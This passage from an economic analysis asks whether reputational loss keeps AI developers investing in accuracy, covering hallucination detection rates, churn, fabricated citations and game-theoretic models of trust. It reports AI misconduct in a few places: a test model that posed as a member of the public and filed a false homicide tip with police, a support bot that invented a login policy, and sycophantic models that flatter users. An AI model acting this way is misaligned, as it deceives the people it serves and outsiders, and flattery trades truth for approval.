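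Nobody recorded how many fabricated references models gave authors, so the share that authors caught before publication can only be guessed. Suppose authors took one reference in twenty from a model, and the model had invented one in ten of those. Then 0.5 percent of all the references in their drafts were fabricated, and the authors let at least a quarter of these through. If they took one reference in ten from a model, they let through at least 13 percent, and if they took one in fifty, at least 66 percent. On these guesses, authors caught at most 34 to 87 percent of the fabrications, even though a nonexistent paper is among the easiest errors to check for.

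Fabricated references can pass peer review and remain uncorrected after publication. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) reports on an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The audit found that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 percent of the papers with fabricated references, though some of those papers were recent and journals may still correct them. Topaz became interested in the problem after he used a chatbot to polish a commentary and a journal editor found a false reference that he had missed when checking it.

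Journals, like courts, hold the user responsible for AI errors. In July 2026 the American journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary about the aging brain after finding references it couldn't verify. The authors admitted they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn article numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes this case and a Hong Kong paper whose senior author gave up a post as associate dean after a similar discovery. The *PNAS* notice named Copilot, so readers could learn which tool had failed, but the journal's rules made the authors fully responsible for what it produced.

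### Telling other people

Most people who find an error have little reason to tell anyone else. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson, a scholar whose name appeared in a hallucinated citation, and that she was surprised to hear about it. An editor can solve the journal's problem with less work by just asking the author to delete the citation.

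Chatbot users can flag a bad answer with a thumbs-down button. The developer can use the flag to improve the model, but other customers never see it. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so a low number of flags may mean that the answers are good or that the errors are hard to notice.

Newspapers reach many more people. According to Robert, Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months of his database, and interest has since eased. Much of this coverage is about careless lawyers, so any damage falls more on the AI industry's shared reputation than on any one developer.

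Outsiders may learn little about an AI's errors unless the developer tells them, as an incident in Philadelphia shows. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing.

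Philadelphia police did not notice a false tip that an Anthropic AI model submitted to their unsolved murder website. The tip sat among the site's spam and never reached an investigator. An officer who read it would still have struggled to trace it, because the model had posed as a member of the public (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). Police found the submission in the site's records only after Anthropic notified them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to October 7.

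That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the submission and then tell the police, who complained that they had heard nothing for months. Two days after telling them, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended action and does not name the affected organizations, partly at their request.

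The tip came from an internal test, so it is weak evidence about how often subscribers detect false answers. The spam filter spared investigators a false lead, but it also hid the error, and Anthropic drew criticism for something no outsider had found. A developer that did not record or disclose its tests would have avoided the headlines. The number of incidents in the press therefore depends partly on how much each developer discloses.

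### Estimating the errors nobody reported

Known cases are a biased sample of errors. Most come from places where someone has a reason to check, such as courtrooms, and errors that are easy to prove are overrepresented. Charlotin's coverage is strongest in the United States because court information is more accessible there. Barrister Matthew Lee's count of British cases reached 100 in October 2026, including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

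The bias can distort trends. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. A November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The improvement is probably real, but a fall in caught errors can exaggerate it.

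Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in legal research, of which 100 are invented cases and 900 are misreadings of real cases. If someone catches half of the invented cases and one in a hundred of the misreadings, the public record shows 59 errors, 50 of them invented cases. If a better model halves the number of invented cases and nothing else changes, the record shows 34 errors. Caught errors have fallen by 42 percent, but total errors have fallen by only 5 percent.

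To count the errors that nobody reported, an auditor has to check answers that nobody complained about:

1. Draw a random sample of answers from the developer's logs, separately for each kind of use, whether or not users complained.
2. Ask experts to check every factual claim in the sample, without telling them which answers drew complaints.
3. For each false answer, find out whether the user detected it. The logs show whether she corrected the model or flagged the answer. A questionnaire some weeks later can show whether she discovered the mistake afterwards and what she blamed for it.
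4. Divide the number of detected errors by the number that the experts found.

An auditor needs a large sample to estimate the detection rate usefully. If 2 percent of answers are false, 5,000 answers contain about 100 errors. If users detected five of them, the best estimate of the detection rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11 percent. The running example without churn requires a detection rate of 0.63 percent. To show that the true rate is below that, the auditor would need about 480 errors with no detections, which means checking about 24,000 answers.

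Software can reduce experts' work by flagging suspicious answers, but experts still have to check those answers and a random sample of the rest. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, researchers started with 464 candidate references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated when they checked by hand. Counting every candidate would have overstated the number of hallucinated references about fifteenfold.

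The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in surveys of AI research at 17 percent. The researchers then checked the source files of 50 surveys and corrected the rate to about 0.14 percent. Most of the apparent fabrications were errors in how their method extracted and classified citations.

The detection rate also looks too low when experts mark true answers as false. Suppose a sample of 1,000 answers contains 20 errors, and users detected two of them, or 10 percent. An expert who wrongly marks 3 percent of the 980 true answers as false adds about 29 to the error count, and users could not have detected these because they aren't errors. The estimate drops to two in 49, or 4 percent. A second expert should therefore recheck every answer that the first one marks as false.

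Experts also miss errors. If two people check the same sample independently, the overlap between their findings shows roughly how many both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second checker found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 percent. If the second checker also found 60 percent of all the errors, there were 50 in total, and both checkers missed four. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, gives too low a total if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

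Such a study needs the developer's help, because the developer holds the logs. Researchers without access could recruit users who agree to share their conversations, though people may check answers more carefully when they know researchers are studying their chats.

### Detection rates by kind of use

Until such a study exists, the evidence supports only rough ranges. The table compares these ranges with the detection rates required in the running example, which at a response rate of 10 percent are 0.63 percent without churn and 5 to 8.4 percent at real rates of churn.

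| Kind of use | Estimated detection rate | Above 0.63%? | Above 5 to 8.4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references, checked by the author | 34 to 87% | Yes | Yes |
| News questions | 3 to 10% | Yes | Perhaps |
| Everyday questions of all kinds | 1.6 to 5% | Yes | Probably not |
| Advice whose results take months to appear | Below 1% | Unclear | No |

The range for references is based on guesses about how authors use AI models. The ranges for news and everyday questions come from the survey and assume that participants had used AI models for one to three years. The last row is a judgment, because nobody has measured it. Everyday questions include many that users can check within a day, such as shop opening hours, so detection must be below average for advice about supplements or pruning.

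The result for everyday questions doesn't depend on how many of a subscriber's 100 answers contain a factual claim. If only ten do, she receives a tenth as many false answers, so the same number of caught errors is ten times as large a share of them, but the required detection rate also rises tenfold. Either way, she has to detect between 1.2 and 2 errors a year at real rates of churn, and the survey suggests that people detect between 0.4 and 1.1.

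Publicity could raise the detection rate for slow-acting advice, because a news story reaches subscribers who never received the false answer. If one answer in a hundred is about health, the model in the running example gives about 200,000 false health answers a month. If newspapers reported two of them a month, and each story named the developer and reached 1,000 of the developer's subscribers, the stories would inform 2,000 subscribers, equivalent to detecting an extra 1 percent of the false health answers. But a subscriber who reads about someone else's wrong dose probably has less reason to leave than the person who took it.

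## Estimating what a detected error costs the developer

When a customer detects an error, the developer's average loss is the response rate times the rent it would have earned from her. The 10 percent response rate used so far was invented. The response rate needed for reputation to keep the developer truthful is the loss rate required in the running example divided by the estimated detection rate.

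| Kind of use | Detection rate | Response rate needed without churn | At OpenAI's churn | At Google's churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 3 to 10% | 0.6 to 2.1% | 5 to 17% | 8 to 28% |
| Everyday questions | 1.6 to 5% | 1.3 to 3.9% | 10 to 31% | 17 to 53% |
| Advice whose results take months to appear | Below 1% | Above 6.3% | Above 50% | Above 84% |

### Measuring how many customers leave

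A developer can estimate the response rate by comparing subscribers who caught an error with similar subscribers who didn't. If 6 percent of the subscribers who told the model it was wrong cancel within a month, against 4.8 percent of the others, the response rate is 1.2 percent, because 4.8 percent would have left anyway. The developer would need about 5,600 subscribers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

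People who catch errors differ from other subscribers in ways that distort this comparison. They probably use the model more, and heavy users may be less likely to cancel whether or not they catch an error. The developer should therefore compare people with similar usage who subscribed at about the same time.

Outsiders can't see these records, but they can survey people who canceled about why they left. Such a survey measures the loss rate directly, without separate estimates of detection and response. In the running example, each subscriber of a careful developer receives two false answers a month. Suppose 4.8 percent of subscribers leave each month, as OpenAI's established subscribers do, and one in ten of those leaves because of a false answer. Then false answers drive away 0.48 percent of subscribers a month, a loss rate of 0.24 percent per false answer. With the other departures counted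 as churn, the threshold is 0.35 percent, so reputation would be too weak. It would be strong enough if false answers caused at least one in seven departures.

Exit surveys have their own errors. Someone who canceled to save money may complain about mistakes, and someone who lost confidence gradually may not remember any particular answer.

### Customers who trust less but stay

Programmers are a useful group to study because faulty code often fails visibly, so they detect more errors than most customers do. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools'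 output fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025.

Use rose by 17 points in the same year that trust fell by 10. Some users may still have quit over errors, because new users can hide departures in the total. If 5 of every 62 users had quit and 22 new ones had joined, the survey would show the same rise. Some programmers also can't cancel their tools, because their employers chose and pay for them.

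Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but the two surveys don't seem to have offered the same answer choices. In 2026, 48 percent chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which someone who distrusted AI in 2025 could choose without changing their mind. Only 7 percent trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions, and 12 percent did not trust it for most work tasks. Yet 73 percent of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

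These programmers seem to respond to errors by relying on the model for fewer things. That costs the developer nothing if the programmers pay a flat fee. A subscriber who stops asking about her medication but still has the model draft her emails pays the same 20 dollars a month, and the developer saves the cost of answering the medical questions. But if a business pays per answer, the developer loses revenue as soon as the business asks less. If a law firm moves a tenth of its questions to a rival after each error it detects, each detected error costs the developer a tenth of the rent from that account, even though the firm never closes the account.

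### Why a dissatisfied customer may not switch

Switching appears easy for anyone who already has an account with a rival developer, and many people use more than one AI model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users and found that 82.4 percent used two or more models, with an average of 2.83. An earlier questionnaire in *LLMartini* (2025) found that 93 percent used two or more.

But a second account also gives her a reason to stay, because she can use it to check the first. Several people interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) compared answers across models when they needed reliable information. One pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. Another kept giving the same model more test cases until its output passed. This checking raises the detection rate, but customers who expect errors and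 have a routine for catching them have less reason to cancel over one. Many second accounts are probably free, so abandoning them would cost the developer little.

Switching models can be expensive for business users. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) sent through the model marketplace OpenRouter, argues that users who find a model that fits a demanding task stay with it, and that switching then becomes difficult both technically and behaviorally. A company that has built its software around one model must retest everything before it can move, so leaving can be hard even if a false answer may do it a lot of harm.

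Even if switching were free, it would help a customer only if the rival made fewer mistakes. Suppose she believes that half of all developers skimp. In the running example, a developer that skimps gives twice as many false answers, so after she catches one, the chance that hers skimps rises from a half to two thirds. She should expect 3.3 false answers a month if she stays and 3 if she moves to a rival chosen at random. Switching would spare her about four false answers a year. If each costs her a dollar on average, she should switch only if doing so costs her less than four dollars in time and trouble.

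Her response should be stronger when the error is serious, because a serious error changes how much she expects to lose from the next one. It should also be stronger when she has evidence about a particular rival. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that people who leave ChatGPT spread out across its competitors, so they did not all see the same rival as clearly better.

### The Cursor support bot and the Bard advertisement

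In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, were logged out when they moved between devices. Those who wrote to customer support got a reply signed "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that there was no such policy and that Sam was an AI bot. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum, and users reported canceling their subscriptions. A co-founder of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, apologized on Reddit.

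Goldman gives no number of cancellations. Anysphere had more than 360,000 paying subscribers, according to *Anysphere*, an undated profile by the investment firm MVP. If a quarter of them had heard the story and 1 percent of those had canceled, Anysphere would have lost 900 subscribers, too few for an outsider to notice. At 10 percent, it would have lost 9,000. Seven weeks later the company said its annualized revenue had passed 500 million dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anysphere, Now Valued at $9.9 Billion, Breaks AI Revenue Records* (2025). Revenue was growing so fast that even the larger loss would have been hard to see.

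Some of the cancellations may not have been responses to a detected error. A customer who worked on both a laptop and a desktop had good reason to cancel if she believed the bot, because the policy it invented would have made the product less useful to her. One customer Goldman interviewed stopped using Cursor for another reason, an error message that never cleared. She easily noticed that the product had stopped working, whereas a false answer about history or medicine leaves the product working as usual.

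Google had a more expensive embarrassment in February 2023, as it prepared to release its chatbot Bard. An advertisement showed Bard saying that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a European telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 100 billion dollars in market value in a day, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*.

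Bard had no paying customers to lose, so we can't use the fall in Google's share price to measure a response rate. Google also gave an unimpressive presentation that day, one day after Microsoft demonstrated a version of its search engine with ChatGPT's functions built in. Investors probably lowered their estimate of Google's chances because they thought it was falling behind in AI, and the false answer was one sign among several. A similar mistake by a chatbot today would surprise investors much less.

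*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21 percent of share value after AI incidents, but it covers only five American firms. A collapse at one of them could account for most of that average. The firms used AI rather than selling it, so the result is better evidence about banks than about AI developers.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

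The best evidence on what exposure costs a company comes from British finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017) examines how companies' share prices changed when regulators announced penalties against them. At the time, British regulators published nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. American investors, by contrast, usually learn about a case in stages over several years.

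The economists began with 341 announcements between 2001 and January 2011 and kept 40, mainly by dropping cases against individuals and unlisted firms and cases that had leaked to the press. They compared each firm's share price over three days with the price expected from the overall movement of the market. They then subtracted the fine and any compensation from the fall in the firm's market value and treated the remainder as the reputational loss.

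The reputational loss depended on who had been harmed. In 26 cases the victims were the firm's own customers or investors, such as people who had been sold unsuitable financial products. These firms lost 2.31 percent of their market value on top of the penalties. In the other 14 cases the victims were outsiders, such as other traders in the market or people harmed by money laundering. These firms' reputational loss was indistinguishable from zero, and their shares rose slightly. Across all 40 cases, the firms' market value fell by about nine times the amount of the penalties. The size of the fine did not predict the size of the reputational loss, and larger firms lost a smaller share of their value.

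In the running example, the developer's 10 million subscribers are worth about 800 dollars each, or 8 billion dollars. A loss of 2.31 percent would be 185 million dollars, as much as 18 months of skimping would save. Exposure alone would therefore deter skimping if each month of skimping carried more than about a 5 percent chance of it. That chance would be hard to reach, because in the British cases a regulator had established what the firm did, while a subscriber who catches a false answer learns only that the model was wrong. The 2.31 percent figure is better suited to estimating the cost of a proven cut in reliability spending than the cost of an ordinary error.

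The difference between customers and outsiders applies to AI. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges that Google's Gemini repeatedly and falsely stated that the state had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, and that clients canceled as a result, according to The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?*. If so, the error damaged Wolf River's reputation rather than Google's.

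The people who read the false statement believed it, so they had no reason to leave Google. Wolf River discovered the error and traced it, so it counts toward the detection rate, but the contractor could punish Google only by giving up whatever Google products it bought. Its response rate, measured in rent, is close to zero even though its losses may be large, so it had to turn to the courts.

Harming outsiders could still hurt a developer if its customers cared about them or feared the same treatment. A business owner who reads about Wolf River may worry about what Gemini tells people about her own company. But canceling her subscription would not stop Gemini from describing her company to others, so she would lose the service without removing the risk. In VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose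 much greater penalties when the victims are outsiders, because reputational damage is so small in those cases.

### Whether there is a rent to lose

The response rate measures how many customers leave after a detected error, and the rent measures what the developer loses with each one. For some developers the current rent may be zero or negative. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

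That loss doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each subscriber, because only costs it could still avoid reduce the rent. Companies rarely publish those costs separately, and whether to include the next training run is a matter of judgment.

If the present rent is near zero, the developer can lose only the profit it expects to earn later. Suppose 4.8 percent of subscribers leave each month and the discount factor is 0.99. A subscriber who yields 9 dollars a month starting now is worth about 156 dollars. If that income starts only after two years, she is worth 38 dollars, mainly because just 31 percent of today's subscribers would remain. The loss rate needed to deter skimping then rises about fourfold, from roughly 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

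Investors' valuations may make a subscriber worth more than this. The June 2025 funding round valued Anysphere at 9.9 billion dollars when its annualized revenue was about 500 million, or nearly 20 times that revenue. At that ratio, a subscriber who pays 20 dollars a month adds about 4,750 dollars to the company's value. This overstates the cost of losing one subscriber, because investors were paying mostly for expected growth. Still, a developer that needs to raise money soon has a strong reason to avoid any scandal that would slow its growth. It has much less reason to worry about errors that never become public, since investors see only the total number of subscribers.

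The effect of losses on incentives is therefore ambiguous. A developer that expects large future profits may protect its reputation even while it loses money. If its managers begin to doubt that the profits will come, they have less reason to protect its reputation and more need for the money that skimping saves.

### Starting again under a new name

The rent also overstates the developer's loss if a seller can easily replace a damaged reputation with a fresh one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for AI agents that sell services to people and other agents. An agent's owner may be hard to identify, so the agent can abandon its name after cheating and return under another.

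In the model, buyers entrust more business to an agent with a higher average rating and a longer record behind that rating. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes some of the value entrusted to it and accepts a worse reputation.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 dollars a month for a 5 percent fee. It can earn 50 dollars honestly or keep the whole 1,000, which is 950 dollars more. If it steals, it earns nothing until buyers trust its new name, then 50 dollars a month again. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, stealing pays if rebuilding trust takes no more than about 21 months. Reputation is therefore not enough to keep agents honest in a market where new names win trust within a few months.

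Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that must start over without a reputation after cheating with one that keeps its old name. Keeping the name makes cheating more tempting for an agent with a good record, because part of its reputation survives. An agent with a bad record would instead benefit from starting over. The comparison holds the value of each future position fixed, so it isolates the direct effect of the surviving reputation.

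They find that a better reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat, because a trusted agent handles more money. The temptation to skimp on reliability is less affected. In the running example, a developer with twice as many subscribers saves twice as much by skimping and has twice as much to lose, so its size doesn't change whether skimping is profitable.

A large AI developer can't easily change its name, and its customers, investors and regulators know who runs it. But it can replace its model, keeping the goodwill attached to its brand while making complaints about the old model seem out of date. A subscriber who caught several errors last spring can reasonably consider them weak evidence about the model she uses now.

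A new release may also bring back customers who left, since the card-payment study found more switching and renewing when a stronger model came out. Suppose half of the subscribers who leave over a false answer return six months later, when the next version is released. The developer then loses about 83 dollars on average for each subscriber who leaves, instead of 156, and the loss rate needed to deter skimping nearly doubles.

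New versions also hurt careful developers. A good record with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one, so a developer that has spent heavily on reliability has to demonstrate it again. How much of the record carries over depends on whether customers attribute errors to the particular model or to the way the company works. If they blame the company, its reputation, good or bad, carries over to the new model.

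Small providers are more like the sellers that Gatta and colleagues describe. A company that puts its own interface on a freely available model can close its website and open another at little cost. Customers of the new site would have little way of knowing that they had dealt with the company before.

### Customers who reward agreement

Customers leave when they think an answer is false, and they may think so of a true answer that contradicts what they already believe. All these estimates assume instead that customers leave because the answer is false.

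Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (not the Shapiro who calculated the quality premium) analyzed this problem for newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Newspaper readers can't always check the news, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports seem plausible. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports toward what its readers already believe, and it does so even though they would prefer the truth.

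The same reasoning applies to the subscriber who asks whether a daily supplement will protect his heart. Suppose he is 80 percent sure that it will, and thinks his AI model is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 90 percent of the time). He would then expect an excellent model to have an 80 percent chance of saying yes, and an ordinary one a 74 percent chance. If the model says yes, his belief that it is excellent rises from 50 to 52 percent, and if it says no, his belief falls to 43 percent.

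If an ordinary model's evidence points to "no," that answer has a 69 percent chance of being correct, given the subscriber's starting belief and the model's error rate. The developer would still improve its reputation by having the model answer "yes," provided the subscriber never learns the truth.

If he does learn the truth, the incentive reverses. A wrong answer proves to him that the model is ordinary, and a right one raises his belief that it is excellent to 53 percent. If the developer's future sales rise in proportion to this belief, telling him what he wants to hear is more profitable unless he has at least a 30 percent chance of finding out. His chance is probably far lower with slow-acting advice such as this.

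The calculation assumes that the user takes the model's answers at face value. If he expected an ordinary model to flatter him, its agreement would impress him less, and the developer would gain less from flattery. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that some distortion remains even when readers understand the newspaper's motives. They also show that distortion shrinks when readers get independent evidence, and therefore expect less of it in weather forecasts than in reports about a foreign war. A rival newspaper or AI model can supply such evidence, but two models that both lean toward the user's opinion would confirm each other's mistakes.

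Experiments with AI models support the assumption that people mistake agreement for quality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had participants talk to AI models about personal conflicts. Some of the models were designed to side with the participant. Participants rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

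Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar with political topics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them and thought these were unbiased, while they thought chatbots that disagreed were biased. This is close to what Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts. But both experiments measured ratings and stated preferences after short conversations, so neither could show whether people would cancel a subscription months later after finding that the flattery had misled them.

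When a customer holds a mistaken belief, a true answer may drive her away because she dislikes it, and a false one may drive her away if she later discovers the mistake. The developer's incentive depends on which risk is larger. Suppose 1 percent of such customers leave because of a true answer and 0.5 percent because of a false one. The developer then keeps more customers by agreeing with them, so reputation gives it a reason to answer these questions falsely. That incentive is stronger if customers are more likely to leave over answers they dislike, or if agreeing is also cheaper.

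OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. The company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too heavily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off.

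The quick withdrawal is some evidence that reputational pressure can curb flattery. But users noticed this flattery because it was extreme, and they could ridicule it with screenshots. That wouldn't work for a model that leaned only slightly toward each user's opinion. Subscribers can also press a developer to bring back a model that it considers less truthful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic, many users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. The protesters had several reasons, including GPT-4o's warmer tone and the work they had built around it, so the protest doesn't prove that they missed the flattery.

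## Allowing for errors that careful developers also make

A subscriber who cancels over a true answer she dislikes penalizes the developer for doing its job. Canceling over a false answer can also be unfair, because even careful developers give some false answers. In the running example, a subscriber gets on average about two false answers a month from a careful developer and four from one that skimps, but the number varies by chance. In any month, about one in seven of the careful developer's subscribers gets four or more, while nearly one in four of the skimping developer's subscribers gets two or fewer.

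Suppose a subscriber believes that one developer in ten skimps. One month she checks all 100 of her answers and finds four false ones, the average for a skimping developer. The chance that hers skimps rises from 10 percent to about 20 percent, so she should still think it is probably careful. If all subscribers checked every answer and canceled at the first false one, a careful developer would lose 87 percent of them in the first month and a skimping developer 98 percent. Developers would then have very little reason to be careful.

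Economists call this noisy monitoring, because customers observe signals that are only statistically related to what the developer did. Even the developer can have trouble interpreting them. In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, began to complain that it had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It eventually traced them to three changes. On March 4 it had reduced the model's default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program seem frozen. A change on March 26 contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one of its tests by 3 percent. Anthropic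 reversed the last change on April 20, nearly seven weeks after the first.

Customers could not tell from the answers alone why the product had got worse. Anthropic says it reduced the reasoning to shorten waits, but a company that did so to save money on computing would have received the same complaints. The bug was an accident that had passed several reviews and automated tests. The complaints did help, and Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples. Programmers can rerun a task and compare the results, which someone asking about a supplement can't do.

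*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes the same difficulty in cartels. Companies that collude to keep prices high can each see the market price, but not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that one of them is secretly selling more than its share, or only that demand is weak. They deter cheating by competing freely for a while whenever the price falls below a certain level, then restricting sales again. Because the threat works, nobody cheats, so every price war follows weak demand. The companies can all work this out, but they have to fight the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each would have a reason to cheat.

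An AI developer's customers are in a similar position. If they blame every error on bad luck, the developer can skimp on care without losing them, but if they don't, they will sometimes abandon a developer that did nothing wrong.

### How much trust noise destroys

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) is mainly about whether reputations last, but it also uses a small game to illustrate the harm noise does. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes the same game as one between a firm and its customers. In a version for AI, a developer chooses each month whether to invest in reliability or skimp, and customers choose whether to rely on its answers. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first, then the customers'.

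| | Customers rely | Customers don't rely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer invests | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer skimps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Skimping earns the developer one unit more whatever customers do. Customers do better by relying on the answers if they think the developer is at least as likely to invest as to skimp. If the game lasts only one month, the developer skimps, customers don't rely on the answers, and each side gets 1. Both would prefer the top left cell, where the developer gets 2 and customers get 3.

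When the game repeats every month and customers can see what the developer spends, a patient developer can earn an average of up to 2. Suppose instead that customers see only the news. A failure of the model makes the news with probability *b* in a month when the developer invests, and with a higher probability *B* in a month when the developer skimps.

Let *b* be 1 percent and *B* be 3 percent. Skimping brings in one extra unit and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a publicized failure, so a failure must cost the developer at least 1/0.02, or 50 units, to deter it. A developer that always invests still has a failure about once in 100 months and pays the same 50 units, which works out at half a unit a month. The most it can earn on average is therefore 1.5. In general, a failure must cost 1/(*B* − *b*), and the careful developer pays that with probability *b*, so

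best average payoff = 2 − *b* / (*B* − *b*).

Customers would have to withhold their trust for about 100 months after each failure to impose a loss of 50 units. A developer that averages 1.5 units a month earns 1 when customers stay away, so it loses only half a unit each month. A very patient developer that invested whenever customers trusted it would be trusted only about half the time, and every loss of trust would follow a failure that was bad luck.

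If *B* is no more than twice *b*, the careful developer's expected losses use up everything it gains from being trusted, so trust is impossible however patient the developer is. Mailath and Samuelson likewise point out that, with some signals, the game's only equilibrium is one where the firm always skimps and its customers know it.

A less patient developer may value even a permanent loss of trust at less than 50 units today. If customers never return after a failure, then by the same calculation trust is possible only when the developer's monthly interest rate is at most *B* − 2*b*. The table applies both formulas to four cases.

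| Case | *b* | *B* | Best average payoff | Highest monthly interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 3% | 1.5 | 1% |
| Publicity ten times rarer | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| Rarer publicity plus false alarms | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1 (no trust) | None |
| Starting case plus false alarms | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.25 | 0.5% |

When newspapers report only a tenth as many failures, the best payoff stays at 1.5, because *b* and *B* shrink together. But each failure must cost the developer 500 units, so customers must stay away for about 1,000 months. That deters only a developer that cares about the distant future. A monthly interest rate of 0.1 percent is about 1.2 percent a year, lower than almost any company pays to borrow.

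The last two rows add false alarms, which are bad reports that a developer would receive whether or not it skimped. A newspaper might blame the wrong company's model, or a user might post a doctored screenshot. Suppose this happens in an extra 0.5 percent of months. In the case with rare publicity, the formula gives 2 − 0.6/0.2, or −1, which is less than the developer earns without trust. Customers therefore never trust it. The same rate of false alarms does much less damage in the starting case, where real failures are more common.

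When failures are rarer, the developer needs to be more patient. False alarms reduce what it can earn however patient it is, because they raise *b* and *B* by the same amount, which makes skimping harder to distinguish from careful work.

Customers also need long memories. Cripps and colleagues describe a simple pattern that reaches the best payoff, in which the developer invests at random half of the time and customers consider only last month's news. It works only if skimping raises the chance of a failure by more than 50 percentage points. When the difference is 2 points, one month of news is too little evidence of whether the developer skimped.

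### The same term in the threshold formula

In the running example, a careful developer has a monthly probability of about *nhs* of losing a subscriber over an error, and skimping adds *nΔhs*. When we substitute these for *b* and *B* − *b*, the number of answers and the loss rate cancel, so *b*/(*B* − *b*), the ratio that determined the minimum margin in the threshold formula, becomes *h*/*Δh*. If customers detect ten times as many errors, the developer needs less patience, but this ratio stays the same.

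The ratio is 1 in the example, so noise costs the careful developer one dollar per subscriber per month when the threat of departures is just strong enough to deter skimping. This lowers its monthly income per subscriber from the full rent of 9 dollars to 8. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is why each subscriber was worth 800 dollars at the threshold rather than 900.

Iyidogan and Ozkes arrive at the same term from the price a careful seller has to charge. In their model, the profit it needs for each dollar it spends on checking answers is

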